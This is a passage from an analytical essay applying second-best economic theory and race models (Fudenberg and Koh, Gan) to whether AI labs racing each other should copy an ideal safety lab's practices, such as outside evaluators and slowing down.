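Lipsey also objects to the assumption of concavity. No tax on peanuts, however high, could reduce a country's welfare to zero, so the welfare curve must flatten out at some point. Beyond that point, a step in the right direction gains more than a step in the wrong direction loses, and Ng's conclusion reverses. But in Lipsey's own calculations this happens only at high taxes. With a fixed tax of 10% on one good, the curve stops being concave when the tax on another reaches about 94%. He leaves open whether the change would come early enough to matter in other cases, so this objection is much weaker than the one about the starting point.

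The same calculations show that moving to a first-best rule can do harm. If one good carries a fixed tax of 100%, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on another good lowers welfare. Lipsey calls this seriously harmful, but the 61% is the upper limit of the taxes it would be a mistake to abolish, not a measure of how much welfare would fall. In the simpler tariff example from his 2007 article, if one import carries a fixed tariff of 100%, the best tariff on the other is 33%, and abolishing it lowers real income by just under 1%. If the fixed tariff is 10%, the loss is about 0.025%.

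### Imaginary boxes

Some economists would rather drop the theory than repair it. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, Richard Wagner complains that the theory amounts to filling "imaginary economic boxes", a phrase he adapts from the historian J. H. Clapham. He thinks the theorem belongs to a particular model that is useful for blackboard demonstrations, and that public questions call for plausible reasoning rather than proofs.

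The conventional wisdom that Lipsey and Lancaster overturned came from the same kind of theoretical model, so a counterexample within that model is enough to refute it. If the model is too unrealistic to support the counterexample, it is also too unrealistic to support the original advice. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey describes the theorem as a purely negative result, which rules out using first-best rules to guide piecemeal reform but leaves open what policymakers should do instead.

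Wagner's complaint is stronger against people who use the theorem for positive advice. For example, someone might build a model in which a pollution tax does harm, then oppose a real pollution tax without checking whether the real market resembles the model.

Lipsey's recommendation is close to what Wagner asks for. He suggests that advisers stop trying to maximise a whole society's welfare and pursue narrower goals, such as cutting emissions by a given amount at the least cost. They can then check their predictions against measurements. Reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe is also a narrower goal than maximising total welfare, but nobody can measure that chance directly, so an adviser who misjudges it may never find out.

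### Whether the result reaches beyond markets

An AI company's habits aren't goods with prices, but the proof doesn't depend on markets. Wiens applies the theorem to the principles by which people judge a society. His argument needs these premises:

1. People compare possible societies by how far each one realises several criteria, such as freedom, equality and security.
2. The criteria come in degrees, and a small change in one of them makes only a small difference to a society's overall value.
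3. No society can have all of them in full, so more of one means less of another.
4. The ideal society is the best of the possible ones, and it is partly defined by "ratio principles", which state how to balance one criterion against another.
5. Something prevents a society from achieving one of these balances.
6. The criteria interact, either in how much they are worth or in what they cost.

The society therefore shouldn't necessarily keep the other ideal balances, even if it can. Before Wiens, most political theorists thought that the theorem applied only to the choice of institutions and policies, not to the principles behind them.

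Wiens's worked example is less convincing than his general argument. He lets a society's value be the product of freedom f, equality e and security s, and he assumes that f + e²s² = 1. The ideal balance is then f/s = 2se² between freedom and security, and f/e = 2es² between freedom and equality. He supposes that an obstacle rules out the first balance but that nothing prevents the society from keeping the second. But both equations reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that breaks one always breaks the other. The three-quantity example supports his point better, because x₂ and x₃ could still have been equal there.

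Wiens also shows that some obstacles don't change the best ratio between the remaining quantities. Suppose the three quantities still have to add up to 90, but x₁ can't go above 20. The best choice is then 35 each for x₂ and x₃, which keeps them equal, as the ideal requires. A limit on one quantity therefore has a milder effect than a fixed ratio between two of them. But the limit still changes the best amounts of the others. Someone who copied the ideal's amounts instead of its ratio would choose 30 each for x₂ and x₃ and leave 10 units unused.

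Ideals can still be useful goals despite the theorem, as Wiens argued in *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2016). A government may sensibly aim for a market with both competition and a pollution tax, even if introducing only one would do harm in the meantime.

In *The Epistemology of Second Best*, Gary Lawson extends the idea to knowledge, arguing that decisions based on more knowledge will not necessarily serve a goal better than decisions based on less. A juror who learns that a defendant fled the scene, but not that someone was chasing him, may judge worse than a juror who knows neither fact. This informal lesson is easy to accept, but it is harder to say which quantities would correspond to x₁ and x₂. Daoust (2024) raises this problem for work on the norms of belief, where he finds it unclear how the mathematical model applies. Anyone who applies the theorem to AI companies also needs to identify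 these quantities.

### Ideals that come as packages

A simple example can show, without a theorem, that resembling an ideal isn't the same as being nearly as good. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Wiens quotes, imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. The dealer has none, but has a new silver Ford and a one-year-old black Mercedes. The Ford shares two of the three features and the Mercedes shares none, yet the buyer may well prefer the Mercedes.

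David Estlund, another political philosopher, calls the mistaken inference the "fallacy of approximation". When several things are desirable as a package and one is missing, he writes, "the value of the rest of them is thrown back into question". He means only that their value in the package is no longer a reason to want them, and that someone has to assess them again. He is not saying that they become worthless or harmful.

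Such a reassessment can show that meeting only some of the conditions still helps. Wiens takes an example from Estlund in which a doctor prescribes an ounce each of two liquid medicines that strengthen each other's effect. The patient asks whether it would be dangerous to take only half an ounce of one of them. The doctor says no, because up to an ounce of each, more is always better than less. Each medicine does less good without the full dose of the other, but a partial dose still helps. The potassium supplement was different because it was meant to offset an effect of the diuretic.

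Wiens uses the case to show how tempting it is to approximate an ideal, but he argues that doing so can fail even where small changes make only small differences. This is compatible with the doctor's assurance that taking more of one medicine does no harm if the dose of the other stays the same. We can't tell from that assurance which mixture is best if some obstacle fixes the proportions. Copying part of an ideal can therefore be safe without being optimal.

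### Traits and the things they are for

Schwarz thinks there may be a sense in which the best achievable state is always the one closest to the ideal. His argument concerns things that are good in themselves, not for their effects. He assumes that such goods are separable, so the total value of a state is the sum of the values of its parts:

V = V₁(X₁) + V₂(X₂) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ).

Schwarz also assumes that more of each good is always better, and he then finds it plausible that whatever gets closest to the ideal is best. Without this assumption, getting closer to the ideal amount could be a mistake. If the ideal amount of something is 7 and only amounts below 6 are possible, the best of those might be 2.

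This depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose an ideal contains 10 units each of two goods, and each unit of the first is worth 10 while each unit of the second is worth 1. Having 9 units of the first and 5 of the second falls 6 units short of the ideal and is worth 95. Having 6 of the first and 10 of the second falls only 4 units short but is worth 70. A measure of closeness that ranks these correctly has to weight each shortfall by the value lost. But then the closest state is the best one more or less by definition, and knowing this doesn't help anyone find it. People also disagree about whether intrinsic goods are separable. Many people think that pleasure is good but that a torturer's pleasure in his work is not, which would make the value of pleasure depend on what comes with it.

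Even if Schwarz is right, his argument applies only to lab traits that are good in themselves, and slow development and secrecy plainly are not. Nobody values slow development for its own sake, and even an ideal lab could move quickly in the most optimistic of Anthropic's scenarios. Secrecy is, if anything, a drawback that a lab accepts to keep dangerous findings from spreading. More secrecy isn't always better, since the ideal lab shares whatever helps others build safely.

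Security is also a means to an end, and so is safety research, apart from any value people place on knowledge itself. Keeping promises and submitting to outside checks are more plausibly valuable in themselves. Many people think that breaking a promise wrongs those who relied on it, whatever the consequences, and that the public has a right to know about risks a company imposes on it. Those may be good reasons for a racing lab to keep its word, but they give no reason to expect that doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe.

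Goodin makes a similar distinction when he writes that second-best problems arise particularly when people describe an ideal by its "surface attributes" instead of the sources of its value. He means institutions such as a market economy or open borders. A lab's pace and publication policy are also surface attributes, and the source of their value is that fewer people come to harm. A racing lab can aim to reduce harm without copying the ideal lab's methods, and copying them does not guarantee less harm.

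### When copying part of an ideal is safe

Copying a beneficial trait is safe if the trait doesn't interact with whatever is missing, because its effect is then the same in the imperfect case as in the ideal one. Davis and Whinston identified this condition, and anyone who relies on it has to show that the trait is independent of what is missing.

Copying is also safe if the missing condition is known to make the trait more valuable, as bad brakes make seat belts more valuable in a car. A harmful interaction needs more care because its size also matters. When pollution does damage of 60 per unit, a full tax raises welfare by 1,800 in a competitive market and by only 150 under monopoly, so the tax is still worth having. When the damage is 50, monopoly makes the full tax harmful.

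Finally, copying is a reasonable bet if nobody knows which way the missing condition shifts the best choice, and if that uncertainty is symmetric around the ideal's own rule, as Ng assumes. The bet is safer for a trait that a lab already has than for one it would have to adopt. Lipsey agrees with Ng that a policymaker with this kind of uncertainty should keep a first-best rule where it already holds, and he objects only to introducing one where it doesn't. But if someone gives a good reason to think that racing makes a particular trait harmful, the uncertainty is no longer symmetric, and people have to decide whether the reason is correct.

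## The argument applied to a racing lab

Applied to AI companies, the worry about partial imitation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The traits of the ideal safety lab form a set. Together they give the best outcome, and the right amount of each assumes that the lab has the others.
2. A racing lab cannot have one of those traits, a safe pace.
3. The value of some other trait depends on the lab's pace.
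4. For some traits this dependence is strong enough to reverse their value, so that a trait that lowers the chance of catastrophe at a safe pace raises it during a race.
5. A racing lab can therefore do harm by copying those traits.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Premises 2 and 4 are enough for the conclusion, because a lab that can't slow down does harm if it copies a trait that is harmful in a race, whatever else is true of the ideal. Premise 3 is only the claim that pace makes some difference, and premise 1 is a reason to expect that it does. Someone can accept premises 1 and 3 and still think that every trait on the list is worth copying.

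### What would support or defeat each premise

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats several of the traits as a set. He writes that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks an extra year or two would be worth far more now, if researchers used it to study current models. On this account, a slower pace is valuable largely because it leaves time for research. He also wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, partly so that someone can verify any promise about pace.

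Premise 1 would fail if people could judge the ideal lab's traits one at a time. Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, borrows Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which almost all interactions happen within the parts rather than between them. Giving each doctor a separate list of patients works well for broken legs but badly for infections, because the best way to protect one patient may be to treat another doctor's patient. If the lab's traits affected each other as little as one patient's broken leg affects another patient, each trait could be judged separately. Securing model weights may come close to this, since a stolen model is dangerous whether or not the lab that built it was racing.

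The evidence for premise 2 comes mainly from the companies themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept this view in *Who Can Say No?*. They write that each company can slow its own work but not the others', and that one that pauses alone could fall years behind without making anyone safer.

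A company's actions can be evidence against premise 2. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks and improve the model's security and alignment. A lab with no control over its pace could not have done this. But the delay is also compatible with a weaker version of the premise, in which a lab can slow down a little but can't reach a safe pace and stay there while its rivals carry on. The argument needs only this weaker version, though it matters how far the lab's pace remains from a safe one.

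Premise 3 is easy to support for traits that take time to work. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that checking a system takes time, "and time is what the race does not allow". They propose that every lab publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose an outside evaluator needs 30 days to examine a model. If the lab releases the model after 10 days, the evaluator's warning comes 20 days after the release. The evaluation is then worth less than if the lab had waited, though the lab could still withdraw the model. Anyone who rejects premise 3 for a particular trait has to show that the trait works equally well at any speed.

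A trait can lose value without becoming harmful. Goodin identifies two reasons why the second best can look unlike the ideal, and only the second can make a good trait harmful. The first is attending to some of the things that matter and ignoring the rest. Suppose the healthiest life includes no tobacco, little alcohol and regular exercise. As Goodin notes, nobody would think the next best life was one with no tobacco, no alcohol and no exercise. But a person who never exercises is still better off not smoking. Likewise, a lab that has five of the ideal traits but lacks the most important one may be very dangerous without any of the five having made it so.

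The other reason is that premise 4 requires a strong form of interaction, in which the missing parts make a copied practice harmful and not just less useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record a named person behind every consequential decision, along with any objections raised beforehand. If the record can't lead to any consequence, they write, the name is only decoration. Staff might also log the objections after the decision, too late to change it. In both cases the record achieves little. It would do harm only if something else also happened, for example if a regulator read it, concluded that the lab had its decisions under control, and cancelled an inspection that would have found a serious fault. A critic who claims that such a record makes catastrophe more likely needs evidence for that extra step.

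### A two-trait model

A small invented model shows how strong an interaction has to be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers describe no real lab.

Let u be a lab's shortfall in pace, where 0 is a safe pace and −1 is the pace of the race. Let v be its shortfall in a second trait, where 0 is the ideal amount and −1 means that the lab has not adopted the trait at all. The value of the outcome is

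V = −u² − v² + k·u·v.

A higher V means a lower chance of catastrophe, and the ideal lab scores 0. The squares make each further step away from the ideal do more damage than the last. The number k is the strength of the interaction. The product of two shortfalls is positive, so if k is positive, each shortfall partly offsets the damage from the other. k must be below 2, because otherwise a lab that lacked both traits would do at least as well as the ideal one.

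At a safe pace, adopting the second trait raises V from −1 to 0 whatever k is. Now fix u at −1. The formula becomes

V = −1 − v² − k·v.

Copying the trait fully (v = 0) gives −1, and not copying it (v = −1) gives k − 2. The best level is v = −k/2, which gives −1 + k²/4. If k is 1.5, full copying gives −1, no copying gives −0.5, and the best level, v = −0.75, gives −0.4375. Full copying therefore lowers the result by 0.5 in the race, although it raises it by 1 at a safe pace.

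| k | V with full copying | V with no copying | Best level of v | V at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.9375 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.4375 |

Full copying is optimal only when k is exactly 0. The value is then the sum of what each trait contributes, which is what Schwarz assumes about things that are good in themselves. Any other k makes full copying suboptimal, but it is worse than no copying only when k is above 1. At k = 1 the two are equally good. At k = 0.5 a critic would be right that the lab should have stopped a little short of the ideal, but doing so would have added only 0.0625 to the 0.5 gained by copying the trait fully.

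A positive k below 1 corresponds to Estlund's two medicines, each of which does some good alone but more with the other. The potassium supplement corresponds to a k above 1, because it does harm without the diuretic. Amodei's case for slowing down gives a reason to think that k is positive for safety research, but no reason to think that it is above 1. The interaction is the same size whichever trait a lab adopts first, so if safety research makes a slower pace more valuable, a slower pace makes safety research more valuable by the same amount.

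If k is negative, the racing lab should go beyond the ideal in the second trait, raising v above 0. For example, a lab that tests its models hurriedly before release may need to monitor them afterwards more closely than would be worthwhile for an ideal lab. At k = −1, copying the second trait fully raises V from −3 to −1, and going half a unit past the ideal raises it to −0.75. Wiens gets a similar result when he caps equality at 0.6 in his imaginary society, where the ideal is about 0.76. The best response leaves freedom at its ideal level and raises security from about 0.76 to about 0.96.

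Even where full copying does harm, partial copying may help. At k = 1.5, a lab with half of the trait (v = −0.5) scores −0.5, the same as a lab with none, and a lab with any amount in between scores higher. But a lab that already has a quarter of the trait scores lower with every further increase.

The harm also depends on how far the lab is from a safe pace. For a lab without the second trait, full copying makes things worse only if k times the gap in pace is more than 1, which is a gap of more than two thirds when k is 1.5. At a gap of one half, full copying raises V from −0.5 to −0.25. A lab that can slow down partway may therefore be able to remove the harm without reaching a safe pace, so it matters whether "cannot slow down" means not at all or not enough.

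The formula treats the two traits alike, so slowing down can also do harm on its own. At k = 1.5, a lab that slows to a safe pace without adopting the second trait lowers V from −0.5 to −1, while a lab that does both raises it to 0. In the polluting monopoly example, the tax and competition likewise each did harm alone but some good together.

A racing lab may also do better with less than the ideal amount of a third trait, even if that trait interacts only with the second trait and not with pace. Suppose the third trait's shortfall is w, and add −w² + v·w to the formula, keeping k at 1.5 and u at −1. If the lab has the ideal amount of the third trait, its best possible score is still −0.4375. If it leaves out the second trait entirely and falls half a unit short on the third, it scores −0.25. Someone who checked only whether the third trait interacts with pace would miss this.

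The model illustrates an interaction but isn't an application of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. In the theorem, the obstacle fixes a ratio between two quantities, while here it only limits a single trait. So citing the theorem doesn't prove that a cautious habit is harmful in a racing lab. Someone who thinks it is has to argue that the habit interacts with the lab's pace strongly enough to make it harmful. The model can't prove this either, because the modeller chooses k.

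### Copied traits can spread

The discussion so far covers only how copying a trait affects a lab's own conduct. Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory describes three ways in which one company's caution can change other companies. First, rivals can adopt safety techniques that a company has published. Second, responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Third, detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

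Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. He says that many of Anthropic's hires came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

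In at least one recent case, a rival followed quickly. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, committed his company to the same step. The link between the two commitments is fairly clear because Altman was responding to a specific proposal, although a commitment does not show that evaluators have been given access.

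Older examples are less convincing. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published first and loosened in February 2026. *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal blog, raises the possibility that large labs under similar regulatory pressure developed similar documents in parallel. If so, the resemblance is weak evidence that Anthropic's practices spread. The post also argues that rivals have less reason to copy a company's habits as it becomes a serious competitor for their customers.

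If traits do spread, whether this helps depends on what they do in the labs that adopt them, which are also racing. In the model with k at 1.5, one lab that copies the second trait fully loses 0.5, so ten racing labs that did the same would lose 5 in total. Spreading increases a trait's total effect, whether good or bad, so it can't make a trait beneficial if the race makes it harmful.

It can, however, help to end the race. Outside evaluators may do only modest good in one hurried lab, but if every lab had them, companies could check whether their rivals were keeping an agreement to slow down. Amodei calls evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable. Such a trait weakens premise 2, because it makes a safe pace easier to reach. In the model, a lab that copies the trait ends up at −1 if the race continues and at 0 if everyone slows to a safe pace, while a lab that doesn't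 copy it ends up at −0.5. If an agreement is impossible without the trait, copying it has the better expected outcome whenever it makes the chance of an agreement greater than one half. That threshold depends on invented numbers, but in general a trait that does some harm now may still be worth having if it makes a slowdown likely enough.

So far the easier steps have spread faster than the slowdown. Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic took only the first, on evaluators, without waiting for anyone. The second requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government help. The third requires agreements with authoritarian governments. A lab can admit evaluators without falling far behind, so Altman's quick response is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy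 a delay that would set them back.

The acceleration that Amodei admits to is hard to separate from this strategy, because he thinks the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) bases his criticism on this admission. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, and that this induces other companies to run both races. He considers this a poor exchange because he thinks that what Anthropic counts as the top is still "woefully inadequate".

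He adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei grants this in a footnote but says the effect is less powerful. Much of their disagreement is about how much less powerful it is. If a company close behind the leader has nearly as much influence over its rivals' safety practices, then leading adds little besides acceleration. If recruits, customers and journalists mostly pay attention to whoever is in front, a company that fell back would lose most of its influence. Amodei's stories about recruits show that practices can spread from Anthropic, but not how much they would have spread if it had been second.

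Mowshowitz also worries, to a lesser extent, that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, and may later repeat that praise to other companies. Those companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruitment. He thinks the effects are usually good, and a safety improvement is real even if a company made it because of a mistaken belief about job applicants. But the company could drop the practice once it noticed the mistake.

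The harm from acceleration counts against a copied trait only if the trait itself makes the lab faster. The lab would lead the field without the trait too, so its lead by itself is an argument against racing. Yet Amodei's own account suggests how a trait could add speed. If responsible practices attract the best people, some of them will work on making models more capable. Anthropic then moves faster than it would have without the practices, and it may push its rivals to move faster too. Whether this outweighs the good the practices do depends on how many such people they attract, what those people work on, and where they would have gone otherwise. Someone who would have done the same work for a rival adds little to the speed of the field as a whole.

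### Second-best reasoning as an excuse

A lab that wants to drop an expensive safeguard could use this argument as an excuse, saying that the safeguard might do harm in a race and that nobody can prove otherwise. Goodin quotes Jeremy Bentham's complaint that "the plea of impossibility offers itself at every step" as a justification for injustice. The people who decide whether a lab must race also profit from racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

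The temptation the objection describes is real, but second-best reasoning counts equally against a lab that copies only the convenient parts of the ideal. Suppose a company publishes long reports on the risks of its models, which cost little and bring it recruits and good press, while it releases those models as fast as its rivals do. It can't claim to have made the world safer just because an ideal lab would also publish such reports. It has to explain how the reports lower the risk given how fast it releases models. A critic can therefore use second-best reasoning to question a lab's favourite safety measures, including the ones it advertises most.

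Most safeguards have a direct benefit that is easy to state. Better security makes theft harder, for example, and more testing finds more faults. Anyone who claims that a safeguard has become harmful therefore has to identify a harm it causes and give some reason to think that the harm is larger than the benefit. In the model, showing that k isn't zero is not enough to justify dropping the safeguard, because full copying is still better than no copying until k passes 1. If nobody can tell whether the race raises or lowers the best level of a trait, Ng's presumption favours keeping the ideal's rule, at least where the lab already follows it.

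This burden is lighter for traits with no direct benefit. Secrecy and slowness, for instance, lower the risk only by changing what other people do, so a lab that adopts them and a critic who objects both have to explain the effects they claim.

A lab could still invent a plausible mechanism and withhold the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful standard, that a lab calling a system safe should also state what would show it to be unsafe. The same standard could apply to claims that a safeguard does harm. A company that says outside evaluators would make catastrophe more likely, for example because they might leak dangerous findings, should say what record of leaks would prove it wrong. It should also say why background checks or narrower access wouldn't solve the problem with less harm to safety.

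By second-best reasoning, a racing lab should exceed the ideal in the second trait when k is negative. For some safeguards, this seems at least as plausible as a reversal. A lab that has less time to understand its models has more reason to restrict what they can reach and to keep people ready to shut them down. If a company cites the race as a reason to relax some safeguards but never as a reason to strengthen others, it is probably choosing the conclusions that burden it least.

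Goodin also limits when impossibility counts as an excuse. He argues that the principle "ought implies can", often taken to mean that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, doesn't excuse us just because we can't do something at the moment. If we can get into a position to do it in time, we ought to get into that position, other things being equal. A lab that can't slow down alone may still be able to press for laws and agreements that would let everyone slow down, as Amodei's proposals try to do. A lab would have a much weaker excuse if it blamed the race while lobbying against any rule that would end it.

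The words "other things being equal" matter because, as Goodin warns, changing the circumstances may take resources that would do more good elsewhere, and some imperfect situations are nearly as good as the ideal. A small lab with no influence over governments might reduce the risk more by improving its own security than by campaigning for a treaty. This argument is weaker for a leading company whose chief executive can get a hearing from lawmakers.

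Finally, the excuse rarely justifies dropping a trait entirely, as a lab might want. Even at k = 1.5, where copying the whole trait does harm, the best level is a quarter of it. A lab that showed convincingly that full openness to inspectors was dangerous in a race would have made a case for limiting inspectors' access, but not yet for shutting them out.

### Four checks

Four questions help to tell a real reversal from a convenient one, and Anthropic's evaluators are a good case to try them on. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October 2026, six researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, have had access to new Claude models on terms similar to those of employees.

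1. *Which missing trait matters?* The race is the obvious candidate, because evaluators who can't keep up with a lab will report too late. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that independent evaluators can generally look and warn without being able to stop anything. If this is the main weakness, the evaluators would have the same problem in a slower lab, and the remedy would be to give someone outside the company the power to halt a release.

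2. *By what mechanism does its absence change the trait's value?* An answer should be a chain of events, each of which could turn out not to happen. For the evaluators to do harm, legislators might have to learn that they are there, take their presence as proof that the lab is under control, and abandon a stricter law that they would otherwise have passed. Researchers could look for each step in debates and votes. If legislators never treated the evaluators as a substitute for a law, this route to harm is closed, and the evaluators may still do good by catching faults.

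3. *Who reacts, and how?* A trait's largest effects may come from people outside the lab, and they needn't all point the same way. OpenAI's decision to match the commitment makes the evaluators more valuable, at least if it keeps its word. A legislator who relaxes makes them less valuable. Recruits who join because of the evaluators might strengthen Anthropic's safety research or speed up its next model. An argument that counts only the reaction that suits it, whether from a lab or a critic, is incomplete.

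4. *Compared with what?* The relevant comparison is between Anthropic racing with the evaluators and Anthropic racing without them, not between a world with Anthropic and a world without it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman whom Common Dreams quotes, answered Amodei's proposals by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. He could be right that a ban would be much safer, and the evaluators could still lower the risk as long as there is no ban. But if Congress would have passed the ban had the evaluators not reassured it, then the ban belongs in the comparison, and the evaluators have done harm.

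## Slowing down while rivals do not

Even a racing lab can slow down a little, or for a while. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, it argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if the others carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the weaker claim that a slowdown by one lab, without an agreement that binds its rivals, achieves little.

Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 help to separate these claims. Both describe danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time if none has occurred yet. The economists chose their numbers to illustrate how racing works, so the resulting percentages are not estimates of the real risk.

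### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Once it goes above, disaster becomes possible, and the risk tends to grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm is ahead.

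Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but because α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance equally. Pacing generally means limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. Here it means moving along the threshold at speed g.

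Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing together is worth more than pacing together only if the hazard is lower than this increase in profit growth. Because the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the changing hazard does.

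A firm whose rival always races faces a different choice. It suffers from the rival's progress whatever it does, so by racing too it gains the full (1 − g)α in profit growth. It will therefore race at some hazards at which both firms would be better off pacing. This gives three regimes, where an equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing alone:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
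|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle regime, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm has a small lead and is exactly at the threshold, while its rival always races. The leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit rate if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Pacing first would reduce the value of its future profits by 1.5%, so it races.

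Only the firm bears that loss. While the leader holds back, neither firm is above the threshold, so there is no risk and the dangerous part of the race starts later. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 64% with the slowdown and 80% without it. Both firms race afterwards, so the slowdown only postpones the danger, but it doesn't add to it. In this model, the hazard depends on whichever firm is more capable, so a firm that slows down can raise the hazard only if its rival reacts by going faster.

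The same slowdown would be profitable if the rival stopped racing once it had caught up. The leader's future profits would then be worth about 0.370, which is 7% more than if it raced. A lab that says its rivals will not slow down may be right, but in the middle regime the rivals may be racing only because they expect that lab not to slow down either.

When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost ground. The commercial case against pausing alone therefore holds only if racing is not too dangerous. A lab that believed the hazard was above this cutoff would have a selfish reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

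The model leaves out much of what worries Anthropic. In it, both firms are equally dangerous, so which one leads doesn't affect safety. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm that falls behind loses no ability to do safety research. Fudenberg and Koh do consider the case where firms can't see a rival's progress until later, and find that pacing is then harder to sustain.

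### The price of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much slower labs would go if they all had to follow the same rule. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

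Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more of it, but the lab also spends more months running dangerous systems. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole takeoff). If nobody learned anything about safety in the extra time, the value of a month would be negative, and a slower takeoff would be more dangerous.

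A lab accepts another month of delay only if its value clears a hurdle:

| Who decides | Hazard counted | Gain from arriving a month sooner | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all three labs | All of it | 0.25% | 0.25% a month |
| A lab, if speed won no prize | One third | 0.25% | 0.75% a month |
| A racing lab | One third | 2.75% | 8.3% a month |

The gain of 0.25% is simply the benefit of getting profits a month earlier. A racing lab gains another 2.5% because a head start improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A common rule ignores the prize, because some lab will win it at any speed. The racing lab also counts only a third of the hazard it adds, since its rivals bear the rest, so a month has to be worth three times 2.75% before the lab will accept it. With N labs, the racing hurdle is

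Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). If another month would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.05, or 5%, a common rule would take it and a racing lab would refuse.

In Gan's calibration, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the chance is 47%, so most of the reduction in risk comes from delays much longer than any lab has announced.

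Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that labs in the model race at that speed. Because these figures are assumptions, the model is not evidence that real labs face such a risk, but it does show how far their private incentives could be from their joint interest if they did. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Gan's rule is based only on the labs' joint interest and leaves out what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so the public might want an even slower pace.

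### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one lab at a slower pace and lets the other two respond. All three start with 50% of their computing power in capability research and a risk of 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the common rule's level) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
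| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's restraint here brings less than a third of the benefit of a common rule, but it does no harm, and a fall from 75% to 57% is substantial. Much of the pessimism about acting alone comes from comparing it with everyone acting together, rather than with the lab carrying on as before.

Most of that fall doesn't depend on the rivals slowing down. Gan assumes that each lab's work produces a third of the hazard, so a lab that nearly stops work removes nearly a third of it. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%. Their slowdown lowers it further, to 57%.

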